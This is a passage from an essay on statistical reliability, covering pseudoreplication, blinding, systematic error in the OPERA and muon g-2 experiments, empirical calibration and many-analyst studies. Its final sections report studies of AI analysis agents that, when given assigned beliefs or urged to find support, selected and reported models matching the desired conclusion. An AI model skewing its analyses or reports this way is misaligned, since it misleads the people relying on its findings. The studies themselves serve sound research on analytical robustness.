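| 10 | 60 | 11 | about 40% |
| 100 | 600 | 12 | nearly 80% |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 12 | about 93% |

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. The simplest remedy is to average the readings from each mouse's cells and run the t-test on the six averages in each group. Some statisticians recommend multilevel models, which represent the variation between and within mice separately. McNabb and Murayama (2021), in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, show that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent when every animal has the same number of readings.

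Neither method can fix a design that replicates the wrong thing. Someone who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than females learns almost nothing by weighing one brain of each sex five times. The unit can also be smaller than an animal. If the laboratory cuts two strips of muscle from each mouse and randomly chooses which one gets the compound, the strip is the unit, and each mouse serves as its own control.

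Pseudoreplication is common. Lazic and colleagues examined 200 studies in which researchers treated parent animals and measured their offspring, a design for which regulators give clear guidance on sample size. Even so, 46% of the studies had pseudoreplication, only 22% had genuine replication, and 32% gave too little information to tell. *Effects of postnatal corticosteroids on lung development in newborn animals* found errors in the unit of analysis in 41 of 51 studies. Most often, researchers had counted each pup separately after treating whole litters or without saying how they assigned treatment.

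In neuroscience, *A solution to dependency* (2014) reports that 53% of 314 papers in five well-known journals took several observations from a single animal or other research object. None of them used multilevel analysis, though 7% of the studies allowed for clustering in some other way, according to Scientific American's *Statistical Flaw Punctuates Brain Research in Elite Journals*. Lazic's *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (2010) examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found definite pseudoreplication in 12% of papers and grounds to suspect it in another 36%.

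These surveys count faulty analyses, and many of the conclusions may still be true. The false positive rate also depends on how alike the readings from each mouse are. If the correlation within each mouse were 0.05 instead of 0.5, ten cells per mouse would raise the rate to about 10%.

### When the data do not show the unit

A researcher who knows which mouse each cell came from can correct the analysis, but sometimes nobody has recorded the relevant grouping. Huang (2026) describes a case from genetics in *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens*. Biologists use a virus to deliver molecules that switch off thousands of genes, each in a different set of cells. The virus enters relatively few cells, which then divide. The cells biologists later measure for one gene therefore belong to a limited number of families, or clones, and members of a clone resemble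 one another for reasons unrelated to that gene.

To test whether an effect is reliable, researchers often split the cells at random into two halves and check whether both show the same effect. Huang tried this on human T cells, using genes that T cells do not express. Switching off such a gene should do nothing, so the measured effect should have the same direction in both halves only half the time. It had the same direction in 96–100% of cases. When Huang compared groups of cells with no clones in common, this fell to 48–55%.

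More data did not solve the problem. In one donor, the correlation between halves rose from 0.08 to 0.24 when each half had four times as many cells, although there was no real effect to find. Huang then used a marker that T cells inherit to divide them into halves that shared no clone, and most of the excess agreement disappeared. The problem was smaller in standard laboratory cell lines. To discover the problem, someone had to know how the cells had multiplied and include genes that should have had no effect.

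### Blinding and the tofacitinib trial

People who know which treatment a subject received may record what they expect to see. *Animal welfare research is fascinating, ethical, and useful* describes an experiment in which students scored videos of cattle. Students who were falsely told that the animals were hot recorded more panting. In the survey by Lazic and colleagues, 87% of the animal studies did not report blinding.

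Naimi was concerned that patients in the tofacitinib trial who guessed they were on the drug might have reported more improvement for that reason alone. After 16 weeks, 75 of 133 patients on the drug (56%) had improved, compared with 40 of 136 on placebo (29%). Naimi's formula gives T = 21.6, which corresponds to a P-value of about three in a million. The result would pass a threshold of 0.005 or even 0.0001, but no threshold can rule out the possibility that such guessing affected the reports.

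Suppose the drug is useless, but everyone who correctly guesses that they are taking it reports an improvement. About 38% of the tofacitinib group would have had to guess correctly for guessing to explain the whole gap of 27 percentage points. The figure would be lower if patients on placebo also guessed correctly and reported feeling worse.

Side effects probably did not reveal the treatment to that many people. Adverse events affected 55% of patients on the drug and 51% on placebo, and Shen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and safety of tofacitinib in ankylosing spondylitis patients*, found that the drug was about as safe as placebo except for more upper respiratory infections. Blood tests might have revealed more, since an earlier trial found changes that depended on the dose. Naimi notes that the investigators in that trial did not report whether patients learned of these changes.

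Expectation also doesn't explain some of the other results well. Blood levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, improved more on tofacitinib than on placebo. The earlier trial also found less inflammation in the spine, according to *Efficacy and Safety of Tofacitinib in the Management of Ankylosing Spondylitis*. Unblinding is therefore unlikely to account for the whole effect, but it could have exaggerated the improvement patients reported. Naimi suggests that investigators could have reduced this problem by comparing tofacitinib with another active drug that has similar risks, so that a side effect would not reveal a patient's group.

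### Missing readings and the shape of the distribution

Wishful thinking has less influence on force gauge readings than on questionnaire answers, but the technician may still have to decide which tissues are too damaged to use. Suppose the compound does nothing and the technician discards the two weakest of the eight tissues in the compound group. On average, this raises the group's mean by nearly 4 units and makes the remaining readings look less variable. Lew accepts that researchers may remove a reading after a technical failure, but they must not use its effect on the P-value to decide whether the experiment failed. A good precaution is to write the rule for discarding tissues beforehand and have someone who does not know which tissues received the compound apply it.

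Patients often drop out of clinical trials, and those who feel worse may be more likely to leave. The tofacitinib investigators counted patients with missing results as not having improved, so the drug couldn't look better merely because patients it hadn't helped had dropped out.

The shape of the distribution comes last because departures from normality usually do the least harm. Shape gets the most attention, probably because researchers can check it from the readings alone and most statistical software includes a test for it. But the t-test compares averages, which tend to follow a normal distribution more closely than single readings do. If two groups of equal size come from populations that are skewed in the same way, much of the skew also cancels when the laboratory subtracts one average from the other. By contrast, counting cells as independent would produce the 40% false positive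 rate even if every reading came from a normal distribution.

"Non-parametric" tests do not assume a normal distribution, but Greenland and colleagues point out that they still depend on random sampling or randomisation. Switching to one would not correct for the warm afternoon or justify treating 60 cells as if they came from 60 different mice.

The shape of the distribution matters more when rare, extreme values dominate the average, as with the insurer's claims, or when measurements are strongly skewed. Lew gives the example of the concentration at which a drug has half its maximum effect, which cannot fall below zero and whose logarithm is close to normally distributed. A pharmacologist who knows this will take logarithms routinely, but someone who tries them only after a disappointing P-value is searching for significance.

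### Testing the assumptions

Mayo and Spanos (2004), in *Methodology in Practice*, argue for misspecification testing, which uses data to check the model itself for faults. In an ordinary test, researchers assume the model is correct and test a claim about a quantity within it. Spanos (2011), in *Foundational Issues in Statistical Modeling*, argues that an inference is reliable only if the model's probabilistic assumptions hold for the data, a condition he calls statistical adequacy. In *Statistical Model Validation* (2023), he adds that faulty assumptions undermine Bayesian and non-parametric methods too.

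Researchers can use their data to check some of their assumptions. In the mouse experiment, the laboratory could subtract each group's average from its readings and plot the remainders in the order of testing. If the model is right, the plot should show no pattern. If the room warmed steadily all day, the remainders would tend to rise within each group. The laboratory could then discover that something had changed during the day even if nobody had recorded the temperature.

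However, these tests often have little power in small experiments. Suppose readings with the compound are truly twice as variable as the controls. With six mice per group, the standard test for unequal variances detects this only about 27% of the time, so a laboratory learns little when it finds no fault. In very large data sets, the tests detect departures too small to matter.

A test for one fault can also miss another. Greenland notes that making a test more sensitive to one kind of problem makes it less sensitive to others. The plot of remainders would reveal a gradual warming, but it would miss the change if someone turned on the heating at noon, between the control and compound measurements, because neither group would show a trend.

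In a well-known case, the geneticist Gregor Mendel's results were remarkably close to what his theory predicted. The usual chi-squared test would have revealed no problem, because it detects only data that are too far from the prediction. Ronald Fisher tested whether the results were too close, because people already suspected that someone had adjusted them. In 1936 he concluded that the data from the later years had been "biased strongly in the direction of agreement with expectation".

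Some faults leave no suspicious pattern. Greenland mentions 21 clinical trials that guided medical practice for years, although they had never taken place. Someone who invents data can make them satisfy every assumption of the t-test. Greenland concludes that statistical results are reliable only when they rest on public documentation of how people produced the data. For the mice, that would include the computer's random assignment, the time of each test, a list of discarded tissues with reasons, and a note of who knew which tissue had received the compound.

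## Checking the instrument and the experimental system

A laboratory can randomise its tissues, count its mice correctly and keep careful records, and still get a wrong answer because its equipment is faulty. Suppose the force gauge reads 1 unit too high. This error raises the averages for the compound and the control equally, so it cancels when the laboratory compares them. But if the laboratory wants to know how hard untreated tissue contracts, its estimate includes the whole error, and taking more readings does not reduce it.

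### Why more data can make an interval less reliable

A 95% confidence interval for an average extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the readings divided by √n, where n is the number of readings. If the standard deviation is 10 units, the standard error is 2 units for 25 readings and 0.2 units for 2,500. The gauge's error is 1 unit in both cases, which is half a standard error for 25 readings and five standard errors for 2,500.

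If b is the bias in standard deviations, the probability that the interval contains the true average is

$$\Phi(1.96 - b\sqrt{n}) - \Phi(-1.96 - b\sqrt{n})$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a variable with a standard normal distribution falls below x. For b = 0.1, this gives:

| Readings | Standard error | Chance that a "95%" interval contains the true average |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 units | 92% |
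| 100 | 1 unit | 83% |
| 400 | 0.5 units | 48% |
| 2,500 | 0.2 units | 0.1% |

The estimate's typical error falls from about 2.2 units with 25 readings to about 1 unit with 2,500, but the stated uncertainty keeps shrinking after the real error has stopped falling. A bias that hardly matters in a small study can therefore leave the stated uncertainty of a large one badly calibrated.

Comparing two groups removes only errors that affect both alike. If the gauge drifts upwards during the day and the technician tests the compound last, the drift will bias the comparison, just as a warm afternoon would.

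### When a fault is likelier than chance

A very small P-value makes chance a poor explanation, but it does much less to rule out a fault. Suppose 2% of a laboratory's experiments have a serious fault, and 30% of the faulty ones give a P-value of 0.002 or less. (These figures are invented, and few laboratories know their own.) Among 10,000 experiments on compounds that do nothing, 200 will have a fault, and 60 of those will give P ≤ 0.002. Chance will produce such a value in about 20 of the other 9,800. So when a compound that does nothing gives such a result, a fault is about three times as likely as chance to be the cause.

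For P ≤ 0.05, by contrast, chance alone would produce about 490 such results, and faults at most 200. Particle physicists usually require a P-value of about 0.0000003 before they announce a discovery. Even if only one faulty experiment in 100 gave a value that small, faults would produce roughly 700 times as many such results as chance.

The calculation assumes that the compound does nothing, so it doesn't show that most small P-values come from faults. If one compound in ten works, and 40% of experiments on working compounds give P ≤ 0.002, the laboratory can expect about 400 such results from real effects, 54 from faults and 18 from chance. A pharmacologist who gets P = 0.002 for a plausible compound has good reason to be encouraged, but someone who gets a tiny P-value for a claim that contradicts well-tested physics should check the equipment first.

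### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, physicists working on the OPERA experiment reported a result of this kind. OPERA, a detector in the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in Italy, recorded neutrinos sent from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass easily through rock. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to travel the 730 km, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have.

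The stated uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, and *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) lists the claim as a 6-sigma result. If the errors followed a normal distribution, they would produce a gap that large about twice in a billion experiments. But special relativity does not allow neutrinos to travel faster than light, and neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within 2 parts in a billion. OPERA's gap was about 25 parts in a million. The star's neutrinos had much less energy, so they did not strictly rule out OPERA's result, but they made a fault more plausible. The OPERA team said it was still looking for one.

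The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes what the team found. The clocks could explain the gap, but the distance could not, because surveyors had measured it to within 20 cm, which light covers in less than a nanosecond. An 8.3 km optical fibre carried a time signal from the surface to OPERA's master clock underground. The team had measured the fibre's delay as 40,996 ± 1 nanoseconds in 2006 and confirmed it with a portable atomic clock in 2007.

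When the team measured the delay again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer. By February they had traced the difference to a badly connected fibre. Less light was reaching the clock's receiver, so the electrical signal rose more slowly and took longer to trigger the clock. The clock was therefore late and gave the neutrinos time stamps that were too early.

The team found a second fault, which worked in the opposite direction. The master clock ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. It reset every 0.6 seconds and gained up to 74 nanoseconds in each cycle, which made some neutrinos look late. The team discovered this by injecting test signals one millisecond apart and finding that the recorded gaps were 0.124 nanoseconds too long. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos were early by 6.5 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which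 is consistent with the speed of light.

The team still had to show that the fibre had been badly connected while OPERA was collecting its data. They used muons, charged particles produced by cosmic rays, that travelled almost horizontally through the mountain and crossed OPERA and then LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' clock readings jumped around August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when the team reconnected the fibre. The jump of 73 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of 9, matched the fault. The fault had therefore been present throughout the period the team analysed.

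OPERA's other checks could not reveal the fault because it was so constant. The team compared results from day and night, from summer and from spring and autumn, and from strong and weak beams. They also applied their analysis to simulated data and recovered the correct answer to within 0.3 nanoseconds. In late 2011 CERN sent neutrinos in much shorter bursts, which let the team time each neutrino individually. This ruled out a mistake in matching arrival times to the longer bursts, but the neutrinos still seemed early because the repeat used the same fibre and clock.

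Another detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory gave a different result. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* (2012) reported seven neutrinos from the short bursts. On average they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of 4.9 (statistical) and 9.0 (systematic). Seven neutrinos were enough to test the supposed effect because it was so large. In May 2012 OPERA repeated its measurement with better timing equipment. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reported a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds, with uncertainties of 0.4 (statistical) and 3.0 (systematic).

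The original P-value correctly indicated that at least one of the team's assumptions was wrong. People had to inspect the equipment to find out which, and the cosmic-ray test depended on someone knowing that horizontal muons crossed both detectors.

### How often measurements disagree

OPERA is a famous case, but large disagreements between measurements are common. Bailey collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. For measurements x₁ and x₂ with stated uncertainties u₁ and u₂, he calculated

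$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}}$$

If researchers estimate their uncertainties correctly and their errors follow a normal distribution, z should exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and almost never exceed 5.

| Source of measurements | z above 2 | z above 3 | z above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
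| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

In the last group, several laboratories measured the same thing, such as the amount of a pollutant in a sample, without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. These measurements disagreed most, which suggests that measurements elsewhere may agree partly because researchers know what others have found. Bailey also found that physics measurements published close together agreed better than those published many years apart.

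Medical trials can disagree without any of them being mistaken, because they may study different kinds of patient and the true effect can differ between them. In the most inconsistent medical comparison, which concerned fever after whooping cough vaccination, researchers had also defined and reported minor side effects differently. Differences in the true value do not explain disagreements about physical constants, which ought to be the same everywhere. In a small set of measurements of seven constants, 7.8% of pairs differed by more than 5 times their combined uncertainty.

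Selective publication is also a poor explanation for the largest disagreements. If errors followed a normal distribution, researchers would have to discard millions of studies for each false 5-sigma result they published. Faults explain these disagreements better, and Bailey gives several examples. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute reported a value for the strength of gravity that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one. The team took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but wrong assumption about one of its instruments. At the American national measurement institute, a ring that held radioactive samples in place slipped slowly for 35 years and distorted several measurements of how fast substances decay.

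Bailey argues that researchers find large errors more easily than small ones, but that their checks are never fully independent because they share people, equipment, methods or theory. The best results in his study came from six leading national laboratories that measured physical standards such as length and mass and regularly compared their methods, but even their errors had somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution. When the same laboratories did chemical analyses, large disagreements were about as common as they were among other laboratories.

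### The muon and the prediction that moved

When an experiment disagrees with a theory, the error may be in the prediction. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, behaves like a tiny magnet, and a number called g describes its strength. In a simple theory g would be exactly 2, but short-lived particles around the muon make it slightly larger. Physicists can calculate this excess from the Standard Model, their main theory of particles and forces. If the measured excess differs from the calculated one, the difference could come from unknown particles or from an error in the calculation.

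An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States found a difference from the prediction that eventually reached about 3.5 standard deviations. In 2021, a more precise experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, agreed with the Brookhaven result. *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) gives the combined result as 4.2 standard deviations from the prediction, which corresponds to a P-value of about 0.00003.

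*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) then revised the prediction upwards by more than the uncertainty physicists had attached to it in 2020. This removed most of the difference, although the measured value hardly changed. The measured value is now 38 × 10⁻¹¹ above the prediction, with an uncertainty of 63 × 10⁻¹¹.

The revision concerns the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together and whose effects are very hard to calculate. In 2020 physicists worked out its main contribution from experiments that collide electrons with their antiparticles and count the particles that come out. Results from a newer experiment of this kind, CMD-3, disagreed with the earlier ones. The CMD-3 team had counted the most important events in three independent ways, which agreed to within 0.2%, and a panel of experts who questioned the team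 found no mistake. But nobody found a good reason to reject the earlier experiments. Aliberti and colleagues concluded that the results were too inconsistent to average, and used computer simulations of the strong force instead.

Nobody yet knows why the collision experiments disagree. One of the earlier ones, BABAR, has since repeated its analysis with a new method and twice as much data. The preliminary results in *New precise measurement of the e+e− → π+π−(γ) cross section with BABAR* (2026) agree with those it published in 2009, so the conflict remains. In *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) find that Fermilab's final measurement agrees with the new prediction, but say that a firm comparison must wait until physicists have explained the conflict. If the earlier collision experiments are right, the discrepancy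 between the measured and predicted values will return.

### Controls and calibration runs

The mouse laboratory can look for faults by running tests whose results it already knows. The simplest would be a calibration run, in which the technician hangs known weights from the force gauge at the start and end of each day. This will show if the gauge reads 1 unit too high or drifts. It won't show that warm muscle contracts harder, because it tests only the gauge.

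A positive control is a treatment that should produce an effect, such as a drug known to strengthen contraction. If the tissue does not respond to the drug, the tissue may be dead or the equipment may be insensitive, so a failure to respond to the compound would mean little. A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect. For example, the laboratory could apply the control solution to some tissues in the morning and to others in the afternoon. If the afternoon tissues contract 20 units harder, something other than the compound is responsible.

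A negative control that shows no difference is reassuring only if it had enough power to detect one. With six tissues in each group, the laboratory would miss a difference of 10 units between morning and afternoon about two times in three. The control also has to be exposed to the suspected fault. If the technician runs both groups of control tissue in the morning, the control can't reveal an effect of warm afternoons.

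Researchers can also change conditions that should not affect the result and see whether it changes. At Fermilab, radio-frequency fields reduced one unwanted motion of the muon beam, and the rate at which muons escaped, by about a factor of five. Aguillard and colleagues report that the measured frequency stayed the same within its uncertainty. This was a stronger check than OPERA's comparison of day with night, because it greatly changed a possible source of error.

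### Hiding the answer from the analysts

People tend to look harder for mistakes in a result that surprises them than in one they expected. If they stop looking as soon as the answer seems right, the final result will be biased towards what they expected. Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the answer until the analysts have settled their methods. It protects the result from the analysts' hopes, much as blinding a trial protects it from the patients' hopes.

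The Fermilab team measured how fast the direction of the muons' spin rotated, so they could hide the result from themselves by concealing the exact frequency of the clock used to time it. According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment*, two people outside the collaboration shifted the clock's frequency by an amount they kept secret. The shift could be as large as about 25 parts per million, nearly 200 times the uncertainty of the final result. *The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab* (2019) adds that each analyst also had a separate secret offset, so nobody could adjust their work to match a colleague's. Late in the analysis, the team replaced these separate offsets with a common one and compared their results, with the true answer still hidden. They revealed the clock's frequency only after everyone agreed the analysis was ready.

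Blinding mattered because the team kept finding errors. While preparing the final result, they found three corrections to their earlier measurements, for small changes in the detectors' sensitivity, stray magnetic fields, and a wrong plus or minus sign. All three moved the result in the same direction, by a total of 98 parts per billion for the data from 2019 and 2020. The team had settled the corrections before seeing the new result, which made it harder to suspect them of choosing ones that gave a convenient answer.

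One batch of data looked out of line with the rest. The team searched for a change in the experiment that could explain it, found none, and kept the batch. Keeping it shifted the result based on the last three years of data by 24 parts per billion.

Blind analysis does not find faults by itself. It would have kept OPERA's physicists from favouring a particular speed, but it would not have revealed the loose fibre.

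### What surrounds a strict threshold

Particle physicists adopted the 5-sigma rule after many announced discoveries failed to hold up. Naimi traces the present form of the rule to mid-1990s papers on the top quark, which distinguished "evidence" for a particle from its discovery. Journals later adopted these terms as standards.

The rule protects well against chance, including chance results that come from searching in many places. But OPERA's result passed it easily, and Bailey's survey suggests that disagreements of 5 sigma are far more common than the rule's nominal error rate implies. Before relying on the threshold, physicists therefore spend years studying how their detectors respond, and they simulate what known processes would produce. If a new particle can decay in several ways, they check that the signals from each are consistent. They also compare results from different detectors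 and research groups.

Geneticists need similar precautions. Suppose 30% of people in one ancestral group and 20% in another carry a genetic variant that has no effect on a disease. A study recruits 50,000 patients with the disease, 70% of them from the first group, and 50,000 healthy people, 50% from the first group. About 27% of the patients will carry the variant, compared with 25% of the healthy people. The P-value for this difference will be less than one in a trillion, far below the geneticists' threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Comparing patients with healthy people of the same ancestry would remove the association.

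Geneticists also check the quality of their DNA readings and try to repeat their findings in other groups of people. Sometimes they edit the gene in cells to test whether it has the effect they inferred from the statistics. Naimi credits these checks, more than the thresholds, for the success of both fields. The effects of thresholds and checks are hard to separate because these fields have used strict thresholds and extensive checks together. But the ancestry example supports Naimi's view, since a stricter threshold would not have removed that error, and a larger study would have made it look more convincing.

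### Measuring systematic error in health records

Most genetic variants have no effect on any given disease. If a large share of them appear associated with it, geneticists can infer that something is wrong with the whole study. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues applied a similar idea to medical records, in papers on "empirical calibration" that *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) cites. Their method is the best reason to think that statistics can deal with some systematic error.

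Suppose researchers use health records to find out whether a drug causes strokes. Doctors decide who receives the drug, so the patients who take it may be older or sicker than those who don't. The researchers can adjust for age and other recorded differences, but not for unrecorded ones. So they also estimate the drug's apparent effect on negative controls, which are outcomes it should not affect. If the study had no systematic error, these estimates would differ from zero effect only by chance, so any further departure measures that error.

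Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the relative risk, which is zero when the drug has no effect. Let μ be the average systematic error across the negative controls and τ its standard deviation, after allowing for chance. If the estimate for strokes is y, with standard error s, the calibrated test uses

$$z = \frac{y - \mu}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}}$$

Suppose patients on the drug have 1.5 times as many strokes, so y = 0.405, and s = 0.1. The ordinary test gives z = 4.05 and P = 0.00005. If the negative controls give μ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the calibrated z is only 1.36, and P = 0.17. Even if an enormous database reduced s almost to zero, the calibrated z would be only about 1.5. Unlike the interval from the faulty gauge, the calibrated result does not overstate the certainty as data accumulate.

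Calibrating a confidence interval also requires positive controls, because the error may depend on the size of the true effect. *A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence* (2018) explains that suitable real ones are often scarce, and describes making artificial ones by adding simulated cases to a negative control until the drug appears to raise the risk by a known amount. The simulated cases are chosen to preserve recorded differences between patients, but they cannot be chosen to preserve differences that nobody recorded.

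Someone also has to choose the negative controls. The 2018 study looked for well-studied drugs and outcomes with no sign of a link between them, then reviewed the candidates by hand and kept 52 outcomes. That choice relies on earlier research being right. If the drug does affect several of the chosen outcomes, the method will treat those effects as systematic error and may hide a real effect on strokes.

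*Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (2021) emphasises that the controls should also be subject to the same sources of error as the outcome of interest. It mentions a study of flu vaccination that used hospital treatment for injuries as a negative control. Vaccination should not prevent injuries, so if vaccinated people have fewer of them, they were probably already healthier or more careful. But injuries would be a poor control for an error that affects only infections. For example, if vaccinated people also avoid crowds, they may catch less flu for that reason without having fewer injuries.

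The formula assumes that the error for strokes is drawn from the same distribution as the errors for the controls, much as conformal prediction assumes that a new patient is exchangeable with past ones. This assumption is reasonable only if the researchers know enough about the drug, the diseases and the doctors' decisions to choose comparable outcomes. If they do, they can quantify an error that Boring thought nobody could.

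## Finding out whether the answer depends on the analyst

Even after the laboratory has dealt with the warm room and checked its force gauge, it still has to turn the recording from each tissue into a number. It could use the peak force or the average force over a minute, and it could choose whether to divide that force by the tissue's weight. It could analyse the results directly or take their logarithms first. It might also have three reasonable rules for discarding damaged tissue. These are analytical choices, because a competent pharmacologist could defend more than one option for each. Together they allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 analyses of the same experiment.

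The P-value of 0.002 comes from one of the 24 analyses, and it would be the same whatever results the other 23 gave. If the laboratory picked its analysis after seeing the readings, 0.002 is also likely to be too small. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths" in 2013. It can affect even an honest researcher who runs only one test, because different readings might have led them to choose a different test.

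If the laboratory chose its analysis beforehand, the P-value is calibrated. But another laboratory could have chosen differently, for equally good reasons, and reached a different conclusion. To find out how often this happens, researchers have given many analysts the same data and the same question.

### Many people, one data set

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Counting significant results can exaggerate disagreement, since P = 0.04 and P = 0.06 fall on opposite sides of the threshold. But the estimates also differed widely, from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly three times the odds,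 according to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026).

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams used the same international survey, but their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organisers catalogued the decisions behind 1,261 statistical models, no two of which were identical. Together with the teams' expertise and prior beliefs, these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the results.

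*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a larger study in which Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 finance teams test six hypotheses on the same market data. The spread in results across teams, which Menkveld's group called the "nonstandard error", was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

The organisers of such studies may have picked questions that are unusually open to interpretation. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and several hundred colleagues (2026) examined more ordinary research in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, part of SCORE, a programme on the credibility of published findings. They took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts reanalyse the data behind each claim. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no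 effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

The estimated effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 34% of the reanalyses, and within 0.20 in 57%. The share of studies in which every analyst supported the original conclusion was also 34%, but that share depends heavily on the number of analysts. If each of five analysts had an independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree in only about 22% of studies. With 20 analysts per study, unanimity would have been rarer even though the research would have been just as sound.

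All the analysts supported the original conclusion in nearly half of the experiments but in less than a third of the observational studies. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly were no more likely to agree with the original result. The reanalyses tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.43 in the original papers. This could mean that the original authors favoured analyses with stronger results, that the new analysts favoured analyses with weaker ones, or both.

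### AI agents with opposing beliefs

Studies like these take a lot of work. Menkveld's took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years. AI agents, programs that use a language model to write and run code, can now analyse a data set in minutes. They also let researchers change one thing about the analyst while keeping everything else the same.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used agents to study how beliefs affect an analysis. One of their four questions was about immigration and support for welfare, as in the 2022 study. The others were about the effects of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. On each question, 20 agents received instructions describing one belief and 20 received instructions describing the opposite belief. All 40 had the same data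 and were told to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

On all four questions, the reports tended to match the assigned beliefs. For immigration, the agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates from the two sides differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points. The gap among 42 human teams from the earlier immigration study was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. The comparison is inexact because the agents' instructions described opinions about immigration laws, while Miao and colleagues classified the human teams by how strongly each team had expected the hypothesis to be true.

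The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. A gap of 0.008 remained. Shuffling leaves chance associations in the data, and their direction varies between analyses, so an agent that tries 100 models can find some that support its assigned belief.

Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see how the gap arose. In the first round, the two sides got almost the same results. Their results then diverged as they chose what to try next. For example, two agents with opposing beliefs both found that a simple regression linked immigration with slightly lower support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent negative effect, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and adjusted for them. The gap widened again when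 the agents finally chose which model to report.

A reader would have trouble spotting this from the reports. An AI reviewer looked for errors serious enough to make an estimate untrustworthy and passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). The gaps above come only from reports that passed. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, and 78% of those analyses were passed by at least two of their reviewers.

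In February 2026, Bertran and colleagues found that telling AI agents a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to their conclusions, but encouraging them to search for support made a large one. They ran 4,946 analyses of three data sets, using four language models and five sets of instructions, and an AI auditor that read the full record of each run passed 67%. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the data set, when they were strongly encouraged than when they were told the hypothesis was implausible. The auditor rejected 57% of the strongly encouraged runs, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the effect of the encouragement but did not eliminate it.

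The instructions may explain why the two studies disagree about beliefs. Miao's agents had to approach the analysis from an assigned perspective and were reminded of it at the start of every round. They also had 100 results to choose from. Agents with different perspectives hardly differed in the first round, so a belief may matter mainly when an analyst has many chances to act on it.

### When one choice reverses the result

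Gao and Xiao asked 150 agents, without giving them any particular beliefs, to test six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund between 2015 and 2024. One hypothesis was that trading volume had not changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares typically found that it fell by 4.6% a year. All 150 estimates were statistically significant.

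Both answers are correct, because fewer shares changed hands but at higher prices. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates, and agents that made the same choice got almost the same answer. A single choice explained less of the variance for the other hypotheses, with 88% for one, 62% for another and between 14% and 21% for the remaining three.

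Gao and Xiao then tried two ways of bringing the agents' estimates closer together. First, each agent revised its work after receiving written reviews from two other AI agents. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis, and the revisions moved estimates away from the middle slightly more often than towards it.

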